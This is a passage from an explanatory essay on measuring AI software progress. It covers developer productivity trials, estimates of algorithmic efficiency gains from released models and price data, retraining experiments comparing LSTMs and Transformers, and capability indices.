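A tenfold gain requires accidental work to be nine-tenths of the total (p = 0.9). Brooks believed that better languages and faster machines had already removed much of the accidental work, leaving it at less than that share.

Productivity is difficult to measure because two programmers rarely write the same program under the same conditions. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) dealt with this by randomising whether developers could use AI on each task. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

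The trial is weak evidence about other programmers, and the tools it tested are long out of date. Its finding about self-assessment is more lasting. The developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by a factor of about 1.5 and got its direction wrong. Surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them could easily be wrong in the same way.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considered the figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become less willing to work without AI as it became more useful. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it, and 30 to 50% of those who did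 join held back tasks that they didn't want to do that way.

Some recent gains are large enough to see despite such problems. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. A programmer who translated 500 lines every day would need almost three years. Even at an implausibly fast 2,500 lines a day, the work would take seven months, about 20 times as long as it took with Claude.

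For this job, AI gave much more than the tenfold gain that Brooks thought no single technique would bring. But Brooks was writing about software development as a whole, and translating an existing program involves unusually little of what he called essential work. The new version of Bun had to do what the old one did, and the engineer could check one against the other. Developers of a new product have to decide what it should do, so the 11 days are a poor guide to how much faster they can work.

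## Estimating AI software progress from released models

The experiment on SAT solvers ran old and new programs on the same machines. Researchers can rarely do the same with leading AI models, because training one again costs too much and companies keep many of their methods secret. Instead, researchers compare released models and estimate software progress from how much less training computation newer models needed to match older ones.

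If F is the training computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and A is the efficiency gain since some base year, then

effective compute = A × F.

Suppose that training a model to reach a certain test score took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, and that software progress cuts the computation required to a third each year. In 2025, reaching the same score takes a ninth as much, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 therefore has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 terms. This is 90 times the original amount, with a factor of 10 from extra computation and a factor of 9 from software. If software progress were tenfold a year, the software factor would be 100, and effective compute would be 1,000 times the original amount.

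The 2025 model should therefore match what 2023 methods would have achieved with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but perhaps nobody ever trained a model with those methods and that much computation. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, separates this hypothetical question from "catch-up" progress, which data can measure directly. Catch-up progress is how quickly developers learn to reach an existing level of capability with less computation, while frontier progress is how much software advances improve the most capable models. The two rates can differ because developers who are catching up can copy methods and train on an existing model's output.

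### Lines through models of equal capability

Scher measured catch-up progress with training computation estimates from Epoch AI and scores from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which averages ten tests. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a score, such as 30.
2. Go through the models that reached it in order of release, and keep each one that used less computation than all the earlier ones.
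3. Plot the computation of these models on a logarithmic axis against their release dates.
4. Fit a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly fall.

Scher did this for twelve scores from 5 to 60. The yearly fall ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold. An average weighted toward the better-documented scores was 57-fold, rounded to "60×" in the title. Without the line for a score of 45, which gave the 30,000-fold figure, that average would be about 25-fold.

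The line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the computation. A tenfold gain every week would compound to a 10⁵²-fold gain in a year. Scher points out that software did not improve tenfold in that week. xAI had probably used a lot of computation to make up for less efficient methods.

In general, if a model matches an earlier one with r times less computation and comes out d days later, the pair implies a yearly rate of

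r^(365/d).

When two laboratories release models a short time apart, treating the difference in their efficiency as progress over that time can give an enormous annual rate. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

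One reader objected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model were driving Scher's results. Scher removed both and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median, and the reader withdrew the claim. The median is the safer figure because removing the two models did not change it.

Missing models distort the lines too. GPT-4 scored 21.5 and was the first model in the data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models from before 2023 had no usable figures. The lines for the lowest scores therefore start with a model that scored far above them, which makes the later fall in computation look too large.

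Comparing two models from one developer avoids the differences between laboratories. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, beat the older model with about a tenth of the training computation, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and Scher found that this made it more expensive to run, so some of the expense moved from training to use.

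### A statistical model of capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used an equation instead. They gave each model a capability score C, combined from many tests, and assumed that

C = k · log F + b,

where k is how much extra computation helps and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods and data, so differences within a family should come from computation alone. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for every other model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. If C stays fixed while b rises by 0.297, log F can fall by 0.297/k, so the computation needed falls by a factor of

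e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9

each year, or roughly sixfold.

This result is very sensitive to k. If the capability of the leading models rises by c a year and the logarithm of their training computation rises by g, then b rises by c − kg, and the yearly efficiency gain is

e^(c/k − g).

A modest error in k causes a large error in the rate, because k divides c inside an exponent. The Llama 2 family gives k = 0.20, which implies fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12, which implies about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Scher argues that twelve models are too few for such an important step, and that the line-drawing method uses more of the data. Ho and colleagues considered that method less reliable and put it in an appendix.

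Other studies estimate the effects of computation and time from all models at once. Because computation has increased over time, these effects are hard to separate. The studies also tend to assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill showed that if the laboratories with the best software also use the most computation, the studies attribute some of the software's benefit to computation and underestimate software progress. They overestimate it if those laboratories use less computation. Ho accepts in a review that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the estimate in one of Ho's own papers.

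Both methods also assume that a software improvement saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. Retraining experiments have since cast doubt on this assumption.

### The range of estimates

In 2024, Ho and other researchers estimated that the computation needed for pre-training, the main stage of training, had fallen threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Many later forecasts used this number. The table compares it with newer estimates. Where a study gives several estimates, the table uses the range from Ho's review.

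| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in training computation | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and others, 2024 | Mainly statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across Llama families) |
| The same study | Lines | 10-fold | 2 to 400 (all lines) |
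| Scher, 2025 | Lines, median | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 (all lines) |
| The same post | Overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's review, 2026 | Overall judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho's tenfold figure is a best guess for all training, including the later stages, and Ho says it could change from one day to the next. One comparison in the review suggests a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used as much training computation as GPT-3 in 2020 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho compared this gain with the gains other GPT models had made from extra computation, and estimated a rate of two- to fivefold a year.

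*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar figures: a halving of the computation required every eight months, a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold yearly gain calculated from prices. They only weakly confirm one another because they measure different things. The first concerns training, whereas the price-based figure concerns running finished models.

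### Computation against "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that all laboratories are equally skilled. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀ F + period + developer + model.

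The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the score to the points missing from a perfect score. "Period" is the progress all developers share, "developer" is a company's lasting advantage, and "model" is whatever remains.

Models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first with the same computation. A tenfold increase in computation corresponds to a gain of 0.79, so the shared progress is equivalent to increasing computation by a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the lowest estimates in the table. However, models from the middle period already scored 0.70 higher than those from the first, so the data show one jump and then no further shared progress, rather than a steady exponential.

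The differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft used computation about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Even after allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Progress common to all developers, at 3.5-fold a year, would take more than three years to produce a 61-fold improvement. A trend fitted to a few models from different companies can therefore easily reflect differences between developers rather than progress over time.

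At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to computation. They compared Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| More computation | +2.9 |
| Shared software progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Model-specific effects | −1.3 |
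| Total | +2.5 |

On these figures, more computation can account for the whole improvement. But the comparison assumes that training computation grew 5,000-fold in about 19 months, or roughly 200-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' results for the three Llama families imply growth of only about five- to sevenfold a year for leading models. Part of the difference arises because the comparison starts with Llama 2, which was less capable than the already released GPT-4. The figure for GPT-4.5 is also doubtful, because OpenAI has not disclosed its training computation. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while a comment under Scher's post gives about 2 × 10²⁶, a twentieth as much. With the lower estimate, computation would contribute 1.9 instead of 2.9, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient.

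Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose computation figures came from this source, and still found that computation was the largest cause of frontier progress. That conclusion is plausible, but the 80 to 90% share depends too much on one company's undisclosed number to be used in a forecast.

Estimated software progress was much greater for small models. The computation needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers over the period studied, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The last model in the 50-fold estimate is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The estimate leaves out the computation that went into the larger model.

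### Better data, distillation and tests

Tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain this, because the two models are not that different in design. Better data probably explains much of the gain. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that data explains most of it, since developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to carefully selected text, much of it written by other models to improve performance on chosen tasks. Spending on data supports this view. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. The usual term "algorithmic progress" is therefore misleading, and someone who counts new algorithms could miss most of the progress.

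Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is the hardest case to classify. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT and needed 3% as much training computation, which is a 33-fold gain by the standard measure. But training DistilBERT requires a trained BERT, and training both takes 3% more computation than training BERT alone.

Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, although developers often don't say which ones are. Scher includes them because developers will always use existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice is right for estimating how soon a smaller company could reproduce today's best model but wrong for predicting the frontier, because the most capable model has no better model to imitate. Studies that tried to exclude distillation still found rapid progress, so it doesn't explain all of the measured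 progress.

Most data also omit the computation used in post-training, because developers rarely publish it. In this stage, they train models further on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers. If a study counts the improvement from post-training but not the computation, all of that improvement looks like software progress. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much computation as pre-training for most models in the data, though much more for Grok 4. Reasoning models also use extra computation each time they answer. Mertens and colleagues left them out for that reason, while Scher used their scores at the highest reasoning setting.

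The tests can exaggerate progress. Most become too easy within a year or two, so researchers must combine several to cover a longer period. Developers also train for well-known tests, and older models score poorly on tasks that nobody trained for when they were released. When Mertens and colleagues switched from MMLU-Pro to a mathematics test, their estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the estimated gap between efficient and inefficient models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Ho thinks correcting for training aimed at tests should lower the estimates only slightly, because the models also improve at other tasks.

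### The falling price of a test score

Prices avoid one of these problems, because companies publish what they charge even when they keep training computation secret. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, counted the tokens (short pieces of text) that each model read and wrote during a test and multiplied them by the lowest price on offer. They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · (log-odds of score) + β₂ · t,

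where t is time and β₂ is the yearly change in the price of a fixed score. From April 2024 to late 2025, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test. The 90% confidence intervals were 2.4 to 11.5 and 5.3 to 25.9.

Cheaper hardware and stronger competition also lower prices. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than the cost of running them. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science test and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. They then assumed that hardware gets 30% cheaper each year. Multiplying by 0.7 to remove this effect leaves 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which they attribute to software. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of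 AI chips rises 49% a year, and using that figure instead leaves about 3.1-fold for both tests.

The threefold figure depends on using only frontier models. Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model if an earlier one was both better and cheaper. Across all open-weight models, the price of reaching a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from cheaper hardware alone. They suggest that the developers of the excluded models had other goals, such as speed.

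A newer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), found a faster fall. It tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. From 2023, that price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Dividing by the same 49% hardware gain leaves a fall of almost ninefold a year, but that still includes the effects of competition and any change in how far companies sell below cost.

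*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives a more extreme example. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra for it. If so, part of the early fall comes from a shrinking profit margin.

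Most buyers do not switch to the cheapest model every time one appears. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from 21,024 posted prices and found that the price per token, adjusted for model quality, fell by 0.73 log points a year, roughly halving annually. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens. Both findings are compatible with Roodman's, which apply to a buyer who always picks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score.

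Zhu also checked how much the index depended on tests whose questions may have leaked into training data. Leaving out those tests barely changed the ranking of the models but changed the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of its size. The rate depends on how much better one model is than another, not just on which is better, so a stable ranking doesn't validate it.

### How the evidence compares with that for chips

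Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that Roodman's study used a hardware series in which the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.51 a year from 1940 to 2001. The price of reaching a given test score has fallen about six times as fast on a logarithmic scale, but over three years instead of six decades. Nordhaus could also check his linked hardware index by running additions on a Dell computer, but nobody has checked an estimate of software progress by retraining GPT-4 with today's methods.

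Software progress is estimated much less precisely than hardware progress. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the price-performance of AI chips, a doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years, implies a gain of between 4.5-fold and 12-fold over five years. Ho's 80% interval for software progress implies a gain of between 32-fold and 310 million-fold over the same period. Even the low end for software is above the high end for chips, but nearly all the uncertainty in a forecast that multiplies the two comes from software.

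Hindcasts have tested hardware trends on decades of prices, whereas the software estimates come from a few years of models. Scher did make a testable forecast. In September 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall, and gave an 80% range from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. A critic of the method predicted 3 × 10²³, a fall of about 13-fold. The two predictions are so close that the result could hardly settle the disagreement. Scher also expected the tests in the index to change, so a fair check has to use the 2025 version.

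## Retraining experiments and dependence on scale

Released models usually differ from their predecessors in design, training data and computation at the same time, so statistics can't fully separate the causes of an improvement. In a retraining experiment, researchers train the old and new designs on the same text and change only the part they want to measure. They can also repeat the comparison at several sizes to test whether better software saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Ho and colleagues assumed that it does, but had too little data on released models to test this.

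Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested it by training three designs on the same collection of web text:

- an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary of what came before;
- a "retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 version of the design behind today's leading models, which compares each token directly with earlier ones;
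- a modern Transformer, which updates four components of the retro version.

The Transformers were tiny, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the experiments ran on eight GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The efficiency gain of a new design is the computation the old design needs to reach a given loss, divided by the computation the new one needs.

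### Many small gains and one large one

The first experiments were ablations, which train models with and without one component to measure its contribution. Most changes helped only a little. Moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range made training 1.87 times as efficient, and a newer method of adjusting the parameters made it 1.67 times as efficient. Efficiency differed by less than 5% between schedules for shrinking those adjustments during training.

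The gains also overlapped. Their product, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, was 21.7, but the model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplying the speed-ups claimed in separate papers therefore tends to overestimate progress.

The modern Transformer's advantage over the retro version stayed about the same at every size tested, but its advantage over the LSTM grew. In the first version of the paper, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶. The switch to Transformers was therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its efficiency gain grows with the computation used.

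### Extrapolating to large models

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that no model can get its loss below about 1.9, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss falls as a power of the training computation F:

loss − 1.9 = a · F^(−α) for the LSTM, and b · F^(−β) for the Transformer.

If both reach the same loss, the ratio of the computation they need is

G(F) = k · F^p, with p = β/α − 1,

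where F is the Transformer's computation and k is a constant. If α and β are equal, p is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The two measurements give

p = ln(26/6.28) / ln 30 = 0.42,

so the Transformer's loss falls with an exponent about 1.4 times the LSTM's. At 10²³ FLOP, the gain would be

6.28 × (10⁸)^0.42 ≈ 14,000.

The paper's own total is 21,400-fold at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, where the two-point calculation gives 18,000-fold. The paper's total includes a factor of two, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Without that factor, it is about 10,700-fold.

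Small changes in the measurements greatly affect the result. A later version of the paper gives gains of 7.9-fold and 29-fold at the same two levels of loss. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts a 28-fold gain at around 10¹⁷ FLOP.

| Measurements used | Power p | Gain at 10²³ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
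| 6.28-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.42 | 14,000-fold |
| 7.9-fold and 29-fold at the same points | 0.38 | 9,000-fold |
| 6.28-fold at 10¹⁵, 28-fold at 10¹⁷ | 0.32 | 2,500-fold |

In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic because it covers five orders of magnitude. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, but an LSTM that needs 26 times as much computation to match a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so even the second measurement seems to depend on a fitted line.

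Earlier studies provide a partial check on the extrapolation at intermediate scale. For the amount of computation typical of 2017, the first version of the paper extrapolates a 91-fold gain and the later version a 77-fold gain. Earlier studies had estimated gains of 60-fold, and of 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The extrapolation is therefore somewhat high but plausible at that scale. It has not been tested up to 10²³ FLOP, because nobody has trained an LSTM with anywhere near that much computation.

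The LSTM might also have done better with different settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned every design equally, and found that removing one standard LSTM setting cut a small model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Similar improvements might reduce the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, or change how fast it grows.

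### Where the gain comes from

Besides the switch to Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose benefit depends on scale, a new balance between model size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on making models larger. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's published formula, instead of training models, to calculate that the gain from correcting the balance is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ and 7-fold at 10²³. The mistake may have lasted two years because it wasted little computation until training runs became very large.

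| Source of the gain over an LSTM | 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 2025 (about 2 × 10²³ FLOP) | 2023, later version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch to Transformers | 725-fold | 846-fold | 352-fold |
| Balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | almost 10-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | about 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Total | 6,930-fold | 21,400-fold | 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for about 90% of the total in every column. The revision changed that share much less than it changed the total, which fell by half.

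The "everything else" row may include another scale-dependent change. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with computation. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The studies differ on the size of the effect, but both estimates are well above the factor of two in the table.

### A rate of progress without new ideas

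The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.2-fold a year. If a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows as the 0.42 power of computation, it rises by a factor of

4.2^0.42 = 1.83

each year, even if nobody improves the Transformer at all. If computation only doubled each year, the factor would be 1.34, and if computation stopped growing, the advantage would stay where it was.

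Estimates of efficiency growth depend just as much on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their fit gives efficiency growth of 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to an ordinary Transformer the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so the growth rate is zero. Both results are correct, but only the second describes what a developer who already uses Transformers can expect from this series.

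Forethought separates the two effects by holding computation fixed. From 2017 to 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold, or a doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was 155-fold, or a doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of it came from the switch to Transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues give a much lower figure of 20-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP and conclude that software progress at that scale was slower than hardware progress, which they put at 32-fold over ten years. But their measurements imply that the Transformer alone was more than 100 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought's figure of 155-fold fits those measurements better and is well above the hardware figure.

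### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that people apply the term "algorithmic progress" to five different things:

1. Changes to the learning method itself. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes guesses that these have given about tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year.
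2. Methods that let models handle much longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.
3. Engineering for particular chips and training set-ups. This can bring large savings at first, but it has a ceiling, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.
4. Better data, including text written by stronger models.
5. Changes that add abilities instead of saving computation, such as training on human feedback or handling images.

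Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. An earlier version of his argument put the first item at only three- to fivefold, but after readers objected, he raised it to tenfold and made long texts a separate item. One commenter pointed out that DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design had refinements that Gundlach and colleagues had not counted. Byrnes finds Dario Amodei's estimate of fourfold progress a year implausible over seven years. Other commenters defended it by suggesting that it applied only to recent progress, but Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording doesn't support that reading.

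He suspects that some of the fourfold figure is double-counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and connecting them cuts this to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. They might record a 1.5-fold software gain, but an outsider who multiplies the number of chips by 60% has already counted that gain as hardware.

Byrnes checked the breakdown against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes splits this roughly 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. Although the total comes from a real comparison, the split is a guess, and other splits would fit equally well.

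### Larger experiments in 2026

Gundlach and colleagues did not test data or post-training, which Ho considers a serious gap. Their rate of 2.23-fold a year is also far below Ho's best guess of tenfold for all training. Scale-dependence does not easily explain recent progress either, because models improved in the year before Ho's review even though training computation grew little. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

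*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes an experiment that tested the effect of training data directly, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. The experiment combined seven published model designs, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, with seven public collections of training text from the same years. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss, which is not comparable between models trained on different text.

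At 10¹⁹ FLOP, training on the newest data was 12 times as efficient as training on the oldest, while the newest design was 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest. The design gain is 24% a year, close to Byrnes's guess and consistent with the small differences between retro and modern Transformers. The experiment has no LSTM, so it does not measure the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which produced most of Gundlach and colleagues' total.

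Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a design effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But multiplying the two separate gains in computation gives 44-fold, whereas switching both together gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Separate measurements overstate the combined gain here, as they did in the ablation experiments.

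Patel and Han warn that better data might matter less for large models. Poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can learn from almost anything, and strict filtering leaves too little text to train it on. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as computation grows. Small experiments may also understate the benefit of design changes, since many of these changes exist to keep very large training runs stable. The ratio between 12 and 3.7 could therefore be quite different at 10²⁵ FLOP.

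Some evidence suggests that changes since the Transformer can also bring gains that grow with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that a 7.4-billion-parameter model whose network grows during training matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the computation, and that the advantage increased with scale. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so better data may explain part of the twentyfold gain. The theory review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that measured scaling exponents generally seem to depend more on the data than on the model's design. The growing gap between LSTMs and Transformers trained on identical text is an exception.

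Nobody has measured how post-training efficiency gains change with scale. Forethought expects them to grow with scale, because reinforcement learning works by rewarding correct answers, so a small model learns little if it almost never produces one. Forethought calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

### Why hardware and software may not be separable

If the efficiency gain A itself grows as F^0.42, effective compute (A × F) measured against an LSTM grows as

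F^0.42 × F = F^1.42.

Ten times as much computation then gives 26 times as much effective compute, whereas an LSTM would have gained only a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 2.6 requires both the Transformer and the additional chips, so crediting it to either one is arbitrary, as in the SAT experiment.

This affects forecasts whenever the growth rate of computation changes. Suppose it slows from 4.2-fold to twofold a year. A forecaster who treats software as a separate trend would keep the 1.83-fold yearly gain and expect effective compute to grow 2 × 1.83 = 3.7-fold a year, or about 660-fold over five years. If the software gain comes only from scale, effective compute grows 2^1.42 = 2.7-fold a year, or about 140-fold over five years.

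Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case in which capability equals

min(A, F) · F

instead of A · F. Better algorithms then help only while A is smaller than F. Beyond that point they bring nothing until developers have more computation, however many new ideas researchers or AI systems produce.

But Cunningham and colleagues also offer an economic reason why past software might have depended so heavily on scale. Developers expected to have more computation every year, so they had an incentive to look for methods that work well in large training runs. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more computation than they would have, and no way to test them. If computation stopped growing, researchers might put more effort into improving small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Software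 progress at a fixed scale could then be faster than the Transformer's history suggests. Retraining old designs can't show how much faster, because researchers developed those designs while computation was growing rapidly.

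## Measuring what AI systems can do

Efficiency figures measure how much computing developers need to repeat what AI systems already do. They don't show whether more computing leads to new abilities, and critics of hardware-based forecasts have long doubted that it does.

### Whether faster machines bring better software

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software does not improve at the pace Moore's law describes for hardware. Programs grow larger and slower as machines get faster, so users gain much less than the hardware figures suggest. Programs are also brittle, because a small error can stop a whole program instead of making it slightly worse. On this view, a much faster computer mostly runs the same kind of program faster.

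Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that nobody could write human-level software without first understanding in detail how the brain produces thought. But the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised theories they tend to need, which Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". They concluded that brain science, and the software that depended on it, would not speed up to match faster computers.

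Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that software was improving quickly too, and cited the 43,000-fold gain in solving one linear program. He also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. The solver example doesn't answer Allen and Greaves, because a program that solves a known problem faster has not gained a new ability. The genome argument is better, although a short design can still be hard to find.

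Developers of language models apply a general learning method to huge amounts of text, without a detailed theory of human thought. Both sides, including Kurzweil, had expected much of the software for AI to come from studying the brain. The complexity brake may well hold for neuroscience, but it did not stop AI. Lanier was right that a hand-written program gets no cleverer on a faster machine, but more computation during training usually produces a better model.

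In 2003 Kurzweil conceded that exponential growth in computing brings only linear gains in chess ratings and pattern recognition. But any comparison between growth in computing and growth in ability depends on the scale used to measure ability. A linear rise in Elo rating, for instance, is an exponential rise in the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's.

### Joining tests into one index

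AI tests tend to saturate within one to three years, Epoch AI reports, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many tests into one longer series, using the approach that Ho and colleagues first applied to 179 models and 38 tests. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply the test separates models near that difficulty. A model with C = D should score 50%.

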